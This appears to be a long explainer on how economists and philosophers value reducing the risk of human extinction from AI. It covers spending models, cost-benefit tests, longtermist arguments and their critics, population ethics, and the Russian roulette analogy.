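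The $100,000 is the value of removing the risk, but money may remove only some of it. Jones therefore built a model of how much to spend. (An earlier model of his weighs extinction against faster growth; this one assumes that AI arrives anyway.) One representative person stands for the whole country. This person has an income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest. After a period of years, AI either causes extinction or does not. The best x is the one that maximises

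u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] × βV

Here u(y − x) is the utility of consuming what is left after spending x, δ(x) is the probability of extinction given that spending, V is the utility of the remaining years of life, and β discounts V slightly because those years come later. At the best level of spending, the last dollar lowers the utility of consumption by as much as it raises expected utility through a better chance of survival.

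Spending has diminishing returns. If the risk starts at δ₀ and the country spends k years' worth of output on safety, the remaining risk is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^k]

where φ is the share of the risk that money can remove at all, and ξ is the fraction of that share that one year's output would remove. Jones's baseline has a starting risk of 1%, a value of one half for both φ and ξ, and a period of ten years. One year's output then cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and a second year's output cuts it to 0.625%. No amount of money can take it below 0.5%.

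The table gives Jones's results when one assumption changes and the others stay at the baseline.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
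| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Five years until the danger | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Twenty years until the danger | 10.2% | 0.62% |

With a starting risk of 3%, the same equation gives spending of about 27% of GDP a year. Spending rises proportionally less than the risk because each additional dollar reduces the risk by less and is a greater sacrifice.

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. The average result was 8.1% of GDP a year. Spending at least 1% of GDP, which Gilson puts at more than $310 billion a year, was justified in 65% of the runs. When Jones let the starting risk go as high as 10%, that share rose to 86.5%.

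In a third of the original runs, however, the best choice was to spend nothing. This happens when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, either because the risk is tiny or because money does little to reduce it. Changing one baseline assumption is enough to produce this result, either by lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1% or by dividing either measure of effectiveness by five.

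The recommended percentages also seem too high by Jones's own figures. In the baseline, he values removing all of the removable risk at 60% of one year's output. But spending 15.8% a year for ten years would total 158% of one year's output and remove only two-thirds of that risk. Jones appears to have compared the welfare loss from one year's lower consumption with the safety that ten years of spending would buy.

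If all ten years count as a cost, the first dollar in the baseline buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best choice is to spend nothing. Most of the simulations would probably also give zero, although the chapter Jones published later in 2025 repeats the conclusion about 1% of GDP. With a starting risk of 3%, the first dollar buys about $1.30 worth of safety, so spending is still justified, but the best amount is roughly 3% of GDP a year instead of 27%.

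This problem doesn't affect the $100,000 figure, but it shows how much depends on how far spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, spending a whole year of the country's output lowers the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point.

### The case for a government budget

Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic about what money can do. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least five billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they calculate that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

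They propose a set of measures that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over the decade, and they think it would lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
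3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the government's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, leaves $646 billion.

The measures therefore pass the test, on assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider cautious. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With the figures they find more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

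Most of this money would go to preventing pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley set aside at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By their method, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. They give no detailed evidence that it would lower the risk that much. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

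If spending were as effective as in Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley assume. The two estimates cover different dangers, but they differ enough that whether the spending is worthwhile depends on which one is used.

### Does the longtermist argument overshoot?

Shulman and Thornley think governments should use this kind of reasoning instead of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in choosing what to do now. They object that a well-known longtermist argument "overshoots". If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, then even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction justifies almost any sacrifice by people alive today. A government that accepted this might cut pensions and medical care to pay for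 underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation, and voters would not put up with that for long.

They also argue that such a government would gain little extra safety, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later ones have less risk left to remove. In their example, an engineered disease has a 10% chance of spreading widely and, if it does, a 10% chance of destroying humanity's prospects, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and better detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point.

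Ord replied that longtermists need not demand extreme sacrifices. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what a government may force on its citizens, just as someone can care equally about foreigners without wanting to give them everything. Some people also find extinction especially bad because it would end a chain of generations reaching back into the past. Ord himself proposed only that the world raise its spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, until it exceeded spending on ice cream, with 1% of world output as a possible longer-term target.

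Shulman and Thornley's side accepted that other longtermist arguments do not lead to excessive spending, but answered that those arguments give a government no way to decide when a measure costs too much. Cost-benefit analysis has the advantage of providing one, but it can also justify extreme spending. Jones's uncorrected equation gives a figure of 27% of GDP a year for a 3% risk, even without counting future people, and voters would be unlikely to accept that.

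### What a planner would give up

Some economists reach even higher figures. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner who expects AI either to take over the economy and make it grow very fast or to kill everyone. They ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to guarantee the good outcome.

With growth of 30% a year and utility that rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would give up 87.5% to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, and about 46% to remove a 3% risk. Even when the risk is only 1% at the takeover and another 1% fifty years later, the planner would give up at least 10% under every combination of growth and discount rates that Growiec and Prettner try.

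These sacrifices are less painful than they sound, because in an economy growing by 30% a year, people who gave up 46% of their consumption would be back at the original level in about two years. Growiec and Prettner also estimate the value of complete safety without asking whether money can buy it.

Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk the planner would accept to have the growth at all. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With a utility curve that flattens faster, which they think fits the evidence better, the limit falls to 0.28%, so a 3% risk would be far too high.

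The 0.28% limit also depends on how far above subsistence people are assumed to live. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to stay alive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. People that far above the minimum have almost nothing to gain from growth, so they should refuse almost any risk for it. If the minimum were $1,000 a year, the same formula would put the limit at about 9%, and the planner would accept a 3% risk. The amount the planner would pay to remove a 3% risk changes much less, from 46% of consumption to about 34%.

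### From small separate risks to one shared risk

Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, such as 1 in 10,000, that mostly kill people separately. The same value may not apply to a 3% chance that everyone dies together, because that risk is much larger and the deaths would happen at once.

One problem is that people have limited money. The $300,000 figure adds up the value of 300 separate reductions in risk of 1 in 10,000 each, and assumes that paying for one leaves the buyer no poorer for the next. For 340 million Americans, it comes to $102 trillion, more than three years of the country's output. This problem matters less for real decisions, since a realistic programme would remove only a small part of the risk. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10,000 a person, which most Americans could pay over a decade.

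The economist Danial Lashkari, discussing Jones's paper at a conference, raised another doubt by asking whether human extinction is the same thing as the death of all individuals. For a purely selfish person, a 3% chance of dying is equally bad whether or not others die too, so the price can be wrong on this point only because people care about more than themselves.

That concern could raise or lower the price. Growiec and Prettner suggest that humanity should be more averse to extinction than individuals are to their own deaths, because extinction, unlike a parent's death, leaves no children to carry on. On the other hand, parents pay for a safer car partly to spare their children bereavement, and extinction would leave no one bereaved. But it would also kill the children, and most parents would pay a great deal to prevent that.

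Chevalier looks instead at what governments have paid to prevent a similar disaster. She estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on defence against asteroids, and guesses that this cut the ten-year probability of an asteroid wiping out the American population by about 1.2 in 100,000. That works out to about 4,000 expected lives saved at about $750,000 each, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark for a ten-year horizon. At her price, avoiding a 3% risk would be worth $22,500 per person, or about a quarter of annual output per person.

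This is weak evidence that people care less about extinction than about car accidents. Buying a $5 smoke alarm doesn't show that someone values their life at only a little more than $5. Low spending implies a low value only if the government could have bought much more safety at a similar price and chose not to, which Chevalier assumes for the sake of the calculation. She also suggests that voters struggle to judge very small probabilities, and that each country may wait for others to pay. The asteroid figures do support the complaint in *The value of a statistical life is not a good metric*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that governments use the value of a statistical life inconsistently.

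Converting lives into money also makes some deaths count more than others. People in poorer countries can pay less for safety, so their lives get a lower price. Chevalier notes that European estimates are about half the American ones. A worldwide dollar total based on what people would pay would therefore not weight everyone equally, as the count of 249 million expected deaths does.

### What the money would buy

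In August 2025, Jones told a conference that it was straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of US GDP. At $10 million a life, a reduction of 0.003 percentage points in the probability that all Americans die would justify that sum. That is a thousandth of a 3% risk. Such a small reduction sounds easy to achieve, but only if there is something useful to spend the money on. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that in 2022 about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Split among them, $100 billion would have been $250 million each.

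Jones poses most of his possible strategies as questions. He asks whether developers should slow down and invest in safety research, or concentrate on narrow systems for purposes such as medicine, and whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for the research. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended the conference, is more sceptical. He writes in his post *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable.

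If Gans is right, the main downside of safety is losing whatever faster progress would have brought, and a research budget doesn't include that loss. Lashkari makes the related point that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Research might still find methods that sacrifice less, and at a 3% risk it would need only a small chance of success to be worth funding.

Each government also has a reason to wait for others to pay. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a US government that counts only American lives ignores most of the people it would save. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious figures, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, which should therefore refuse to pay for it alone. But if a group of countries shared the cost, each could gain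 more than it paid.

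## The expected loss when future generations count

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. The death counts support that view, since with today's population the 99% war would kill about 8.2 billion people and the war that kills everyone would kill only 83 million more.

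Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and Earth could stay habitable for perhaps another billion. Survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and their descendants could live through nearly all of that time, whereas a war that killed everyone would leave no descendants. If Parfit was right, the 249 million expected deaths from a three percent chance of extinction are only a small part of the expected loss.

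### How many lives the future could hold

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has roughly 10¹³ stars, so if ten billion people could live around an average star, it could hold 10²³ people at once. If minds could run on computers, it could hold 10³⁸. Bostrom estimated that one star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human mind needs 10¹⁷, which gives 10²⁵ minds per star.

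Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he offered a deliberately modest estimate without space travel or computer minds. If one billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. A three percent chance of losing them is an expected loss of 300 trillion lives, more than a million times the number of expected deaths. Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives:

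0.00000001 × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸

The same reasoning makes safety far more important than speed. Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years in settling the universe if the delay lowered existential risk by one percentage point, because galaxies last for billions of years and 1% of a billion years is ten million.

Figures like these make some safety work look very cheap. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids saved lives at an expected cost of 14 cents each. Chevalier, who counted only living Americans, put the cost of asteroid defence at about $750,000 per life.

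### Thorstad's model

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the size of these gains in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count and that people should maximise expected value. But he argues that if the risk of extinction is high, humanity probably won't last long even after averting one catastrophe, so averting it gains less.

He starts with a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The probability of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the probability of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

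v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 3%, this comes to about 32 centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely, while leaving later risks unchanged, raises the expected value to v/r, or about 33 centuries, a gain of exactly one century. The gain is the same at a risk of 20%, where the expected future goes from four centuries to five, and at 0.1%, where it goes from 999 to 1,000. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but a long future is less likely to follow, and in this model the two effects cancel.

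If the century gained contains ten billion people who each live for a hundred years, removing this century's 3% risk still saves ten billion lives in expectation, about 40 times the expected deaths among people alive today. But Bostrom's claim about tiny reductions in risk no longer holds. With his population of one billion and a 3% risk in every century, lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves about 333 lives in expectation instead of 100 million.

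The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period a "time of perils". Suppose the risk is 3% this century and 0.001% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about 100,000 more centuries. Removing the 3% risk then gains 3% of that, or an expected 3,000 centuries.

The table applies Thorstad's formulas to several cases. Each entry is the gain from eliminating this century's risk, measured in centuries at today's value.

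| What happens later | Risk now 20% | Risk now 3% | Risk now 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and value stay the same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk stays the same, value grows in proportion to time | 5 | 33 | 1,000 |
| Risk stays the same, value grows with the square of time | 45 | 2,200 | 2 million |
| Risk stays the same, value grows with the cube of time | 605 | 216,000 | 6 billion |
| Risk falls to 0.001% after this century | 20,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
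| Risk falls to 0.001% after 50 centuries | 1.4 | 675 | 95 |

Thorstad argues mainly against people who put the risk at around 20% a century. For them, a long time of perils is almost as bad as an endless one, because humanity would be very unlikely to survive it. At 3% a century, humanity has about a 22% chance of lasting 50 centuries, so much of the gain remains even if safety comes late.

Growth also raises the expected loss more when the risk per century is 3% than when it is 20%. Value might grow with the cube of time if people spread through space in every direction at a steady speed. Thorstad doubts this will happen, since demographers expect the population to shrink, and the expansion would have to begin soon to make much difference. Without rapid expansion, the astronomical figures depend on later centuries being far safer than this one.

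### Will later centuries be safer?

A risk of 0.001% a century is extremely low. According to Scott Alexander's review of Ord's book *The Precipice* on his blog Slate Star Codex, Ord puts the risk from natural disasters alone at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a century. Even at the lower figure, natural disasters would account for the whole 0.001%, leaving no room for weapons, engineered diseases or AI. At the higher figure, removing a 3% risk this century would gain at most 300 centuries, unless people also reduced the risk from natural disasters.

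Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser. Thorstad replies that they give few details of how this would happen or how much it would lower the risk. He considers greater unity among nations as an example. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as those countries' governments do now. Even if the risk also fell 20-fold, from 3% to 0.15%, it would still be 150 times too high.

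Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they put more of their labour into safety. In his economic model, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments that the future will be safer, but objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas the danger from AI comes from new technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, but in practice each country has a reason to let others pay for safety.

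Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. It would help much less against an AI system that had already taken over Earth, because that system could presumably reach Mars too. Colonies many light years apart might be safer, but they probably won't exist for millennia.

Thorstad does not develop the argument that matters most for a person worried about AI, that AI itself might end the time of perils. He mentions in a footnote that a single system might manage all the other dangers, but says the question is too large for his paper. Matthew Rendall takes it up in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024). He distinguishes dangers that last as long as people are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from dangers that come with a transition. Superintelligent AI may belong to the second group. If humanity survives its arrival, or if nobody can build it, the 3%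 risk may never return.

Rendall gives a 5% to 10% probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. This could be a friendly AI system with a permanent advantage over all its rivals. In that case, people would depend forever on a system they could not replace, which some would call permanent disempowerment.

Rendall also shows how misleading a fixed rate of risk can be. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. If that risk never changed, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the figure is at least ten times too high. Someone who considers 0.1% and 0.01% a year equally likely should put the chance of lasting 10,000 years at about 18%, almost entirely because of the lower rate.

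### How a small chance of safety affects the sum

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2025) argues that Thorstad is wrong to require that the time of perils be probable, because a 1% credence in it is enough to make the expected stakes high. With the figures above, a 1% chance of gaining 3,000 centuries and a 99% chance of gaining one have an expected value of about 31 centuries.

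Thorstad responded on his blog, Reflective Altruism, calling the move a "nontrivial probability gambit" because it gives a disputed claim a probability large enough to matter without offering new evidence for it. Chappell accepts that people may give a claim negligible credence if they sincerely think it deserves no more, but he objects to treating an improbable claim as if it had no effect on the expected value.

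Chappell is right about the arithmetic, but the expected gain still depends heavily on how probable the time-of-perils hypothesis is. With a 3% risk now, the hypothesis adds more than one century to the expected gain only if its probability is above about 1 in 3,000, and at one in a million it adds almost nothing.

Another objection, from a commenter on Chappell's post, was that someone who believes in a very long future must also believe that the risk in nearly every later century is tiny, which sounds just as overconfident as ruling out a long future. The commenter withdrew the objection after working out that the risk could fall slowly, in inverse proportion to the number of centuries. If the risk is 3% this century, 1.5% in the next, 1% in the one after and so on, humanity has about a 61% chance of lasting a billion years. Such a decline isn't far-fetched, because each century that people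 survive is some evidence that the world is safer than they feared, though past survival would not protect them from a new technology.

### Three alleged mistakes

In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2023), Thorstad says that particular calculations use cumulative risk where they should use the risk in each period, ignore background risk, and neglect population dynamics. When the paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord objected in the comments to the word "mistakes", saying that Thorstad was mostly proposing different assumptions about the future. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog published a longer reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025).

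Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a reduction in cumulative risk, the probability that extinction happens at any time in the next billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the average risk must be below about two in a million per century. This is about 16,000 times lower than 3%, and about 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists expect this century. Lowering cumulative risk by even this small amount may therefore require enormous reductions in risk during centuries that nobody alive today can control.

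Ord answers that the people who lower the risk today don't also have to make later centuries safe. Bostrom's argument needs only some chance that those centuries will be safe anyway. Very low extinction risks occur in nature, since nautiluses, a family of shelled sea creatures, have survived for about 500 million years. Ord suggests that even a one-in-a-million chance would be enough, though he thinks the real chance is much higher. But the benefit has to be multiplied by that chance. At one in a million, Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives would fall to about 100, and at 10% it would fall to ten million.

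Thorstad's example of ignoring background risk comes from biosecurity. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie calculated the cost per year of life saved if spending $250 billion reduced the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed that ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years if no such catastrophe occurred. But humanity could die out from something else, in which case the money would have saved far fewer years of life.

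The table gives the results for one of their three estimates of biological risk. The figures for a total risk of 3% come from applying Thorstad's formulas.

| Total extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year if the reduction lasts forever | Cost per life-year if it lasts one century |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18 to $50 | not estimated |
| 1% | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 3% | $160 to $450 | $5,400 to $15,000 |
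| 20% | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad uses a figure of about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. At a 3% risk, the biosecurity programme goes from a bargain to a poor use of money by that standard, although many governments would still pay $15,000 for a year of life. The same correction applies to AI. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century, so even if all the danger from AI were removed, something else might still kill everyone.

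In reply, Ord agrees that a persistently high risk would reduce the benefit from "overwhelming" to merely large. He had made a similar point in *The Precipice*. But he thinks assuming that the risk will stay high is more contentious than assuming that humanity will last about as long as a typical species. Even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would by itself give humanity an expected future of more than a million years.

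The largest correction comes from population dynamics. Bostrom and MacAskill estimate how many people Earth could support, rather than using demographers' estimates of how many children people are likely to have. MacAskill imagines ten billion people living on Earth at any time for 500 million years, which comes to 5 × 10¹⁶ lives. But the global birth rate has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and in many countries it is well below the two or so needed to keep the population steady. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the global rate settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, about one two-millionth of MacAskill's figure. With 30 billion future people, the expected loss from a three percent chance of extinction would be 900 million future lives, less than four times the expected deaths among people alive today.

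Thorstad applies a similar correction to the philosopher Christian Tarsney's model of space settlement, which compares spending a million dollars on global health with spending it on humanity's survival. If people spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, spending on survival is better as long as the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, the limit falls to about 0.15%. A lasting risk of 3% a century exceeds both limits.

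Ord thinks it is safer to assume that a population will eventually approach the size its environment can support than to assume that today's birth rates will continue for millions of years. Bentham's Bulldog adds that if the chance of filling the available space is only 1%, the expected number of future people falls by only a factor of a hundred. A hundredth of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ is 100 trillion, which is still more than 3,000 times the 30 billion from the demographic projection.

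Bentham's Bulldog believes all three corrections together reduce the estimate by only a few orders of magnitude, and that futures with 10⁵² or more happy minds are likely enough to outweigh everything else. The argument now depends on extremely large but improbable futures, which raises the problem of fanaticism. Ord suggests that Thorstad would have had a stronger case if he had accepted the estimates and asked whether people should go by expected value when most of it comes from such unlikely outcomes.

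### Do future people count?

These calculations are all based on the impersonal view, which counts possible future people. In its simplest version, the value of an outcome is the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. The loss from extinction then includes the deaths and all the good lives that would have followed. As Bostrom points out, people who care about friendship, character or art can reach the same conclusion, provided they don't value a good life much less because it comes later or because many other people also have good lives.

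Economists often give later benefits less weight. If people discounted wellbeing by 1% a year, an endless future at today's level would be worth only as much as 100 undiscounted years. Thorstad notes that many philosophers find it hard to see why a life should matter less just because it comes later. He thinks some critics of longtermism don't need this kind of discounting, because a high risk of extinction already makes distant benefits less likely.

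People who hold the impersonal view don't have to put preventing extinction first. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even if the far future matters most, many other efforts may do as much good in expectation as reducing existential risk. Thorstad gives the example of raising birth rates. If only 30 billion more people are on course to be born but there is room for many more, a lasting rise in births could add more lives than preventing extinction.

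A person-affecting view leaves out almost everyone in the distant future, because their existence depends on what we do now. Any large change in policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations different people are born. Extinction would deprive these possible people of life, but on this view nobody has a complaint about never being born.

Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed. Bostrom supposes they would lose an average of 40 years each. For 8.3 billion people, a three percent chance of extinction is an expected loss of about ten billion years of life. Bostrom puts the whole loss in the same range as other great tragedies, such as poverty, hunger and disease. A person with this view should therefore care a lot about extinction but need not put it above everything else.

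The expected loss is greater if future technology might let people alive today live for thousands of years, because they would then lose much more than 40 years by dying early. But the same possibility is a reason to hurry, since many of them will die of old age if the technology comes late.

A person-affecting view can also count the damage extinction would do to what living people care about. Someone who spends decades on a cathedral or a cure for cancer usually hopes that others will benefit. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people do would seem pointless to them if they knew humanity would soon end. This damage makes extinction worse for the living, but it doesn't grow with the number of people who would have come later.

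Many people hold a narrower belief, that creating a happy life is neither good nor bad in itself. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended this belief in 1973, while holding that we should make people happy. Unlike a person-affecting view, it still lets us count the welfare of future people who will exist. We could have a duty to leave them a clean river, for example, without a duty to bring them into existence. On Narveson's view, the absence of future happy lives adds nothing to the loss from extinction.

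John Broome raised a difficulty for neutrality. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better life. If having the child is as good as having none in both cases, then the good life and the better life must be equally good, which is false. Defenders can reply that a world with the child and a world without are impossible to rank, rather than equally good. On that view, losing the happy lives of the future makes extinction neither better nor worse.

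Neutrality has another awkward result when combined with the common belief that it is bad to create a miserable life. Some future people would surely be miserable. If their suffering counts against continuing the human race and other future people's happiness counts for nothing, extinction is better in this respect, however well most lives would have gone.

Johann Frick argues that someone can be neutral about adding happy people and still have a reason to prevent extinction. He thinks humanity is valuable in itself and the right response is to help it survive, much as someone who values a language has reason to keep it alive without trying to maximise the number of speakers. On Frick's view, Parfit can be right that a war that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99% of people. But because the value lies in humanity continuing, multiplying 10¹⁶ lives by the value of each doesn't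 show how much worse.

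## Russian roulette as a picture of the risk

Few people can picture 249 million expected deaths, let alone 10¹⁶ future lives. Researchers explaining the danger from AI to the public often compare it to Russian roulette, in which a player loads one round into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at their own head and pulls the trigger.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, has used the comparison for years. ITU's *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*, which reports on a United Nations media event in April 2024, quotes him as saying it is unacceptable for private entities to play "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain". AFP's *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* reports that at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called it "a total dereliction of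 duty" for governments to let companies play the game with every human being on Earth.

Toby Ord compared the risk to Russian roulette in *The Precipice* in 2020, where he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from any cause this century at one in six. He considered AI the largest source of that risk, with a one in ten chance of causing such a catastrophe, according to the review on Slate Star Codex.

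In a 2023 article titled *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, the policy lawyer Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote that even a safer kind of AI would amount to playing the game "with a live round in almost every chamber". They argue that nobody can control a system without being able to explain and predict its choices, which they think is impossible if the system is far more intelligent than people. But even if control can't be guaranteed, it doesn't follow that disaster is nearly certain, because a system that nobody controls might still leave people alone.

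### Boarding the aircraft

The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology campaigners Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin made a related comparison in a March 2023 *New York Times* essay, the opening of which Lohre reproduces in *Living with Artificial Intelligence, Great read about our future*. They asked readers whether they would board an aircraft if half the engineers who built it said it had a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone. They then cited a 2022 survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", half of whom, they said, gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI.

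The survey was an earlier round of Katja Grace's. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin points out that only 162 of the survey's 738 respondents answered the question behind the claim. Sundin calls this a 4% response rate because the survey went to 4,271 people. That is unfair because, as AI Impacts explains, the other respondents were randomly given different questions, so the 162 should have had much the same views as they did.

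Sundin's objection to the choice of question is stronger. The essay used the version about human inability to control AI. A broader version, which 149 people answered, had a median of 5%, so half of that group gave 5% or more. The respondents were researchers who had published at one of two machine-learning conferences, not the engineers of any particular aircraft.

He also objects that there is no aircraft, since nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI. He compares the survey to asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the safety of a jumbo jet. A September 2026 version in Axios avoids this problem. In it, Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. People can reasonably worry about a design before anyone has finished it, especially if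 the company is already building it.

A 3% chance of a crash would be little different to a passenger from a 10% chance. Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, calculated that a passenger's chance of being killed on a flight between 2018 and 2022 was 1 in 13.4 million, according to MIT News. At that rate, someone would have to take one flight every day for about 1,100 years to face a 3% risk of death. Even an aircraft with a 0.1% chance of crashing would be more than 13,000 times as dangerous as an ordinary flight. The comparison works at all these probabilities because passengers can take a much safer flight or stay at home.

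### How many chambers

Russian roulette with one round in six chambers carries a 16.7% chance of death, which for the whole world would mean about 1.4 billion expected deaths. Someone who believes the risk is 3%, or about one in 33, and calls it Russian roulette is overstating their own estimate more than fivefold. Rolling two sixes with a pair of dice, a 2.8% chance, would be a much closer comparison.

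A higher estimate of the risk means more rounds in the gun. Five rounds in six chambers, one reading of Hunt and Yampolskiy's phrase, would give an 83% chance of death. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, spoke in November of "something like a coin flip", which would be three rounds. But Christiano was estimating the chance of an AI takeover if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. A takeover might leave many people alive, and developers might be more careful.

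A player can also open a revolver and count the rounds, whereas the probability of extinction from AI is a matter of judgment. Russell accepts this. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes testimony he gave in December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Russell said he did not know where the economist Daron Acemoglu got his figure of 25%, except that it was Acemoglu's best guess. Russell's own case doesn't depend on the exact figure, because he thinks people would accept a risk of only about 1 in 100 million a year. A 3% risk spread evenly over the rest of the century would be about 40,000 times that each year.

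### One play or many

Russian roulette becomes much more dangerous when people play it repeatedly. If each play has a probability p of killing the player, and the player spins the cylinder again each time, the probability of surviving n plays is

(1 − p)ⁿ

At 3% a play, this falls to about half after 23 plays, since 0.97²³ is 0.496. With an ordinary revolver it takes only four.

The formula assumes that surviving one play reveals nothing about the risk of the next. Suppose instead a drawer holds 33 revolvers, of which one is fully loaded and the rest are empty. The player picks one without looking and uses it every time. The first pull again carries a 3% risk, but a player who survives it knows that the gun is empty and that further pulls carry no risk.

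| Number of plays | Survival at 16.7% a play | Survival at 3% a play | Survival with one loaded gun in 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 97% | 97% |
| 4 | 48% | 89% | 97% |
| 10 | 16% | 74% | 97% |
| 23 | 1.5% | 50% | 97% |
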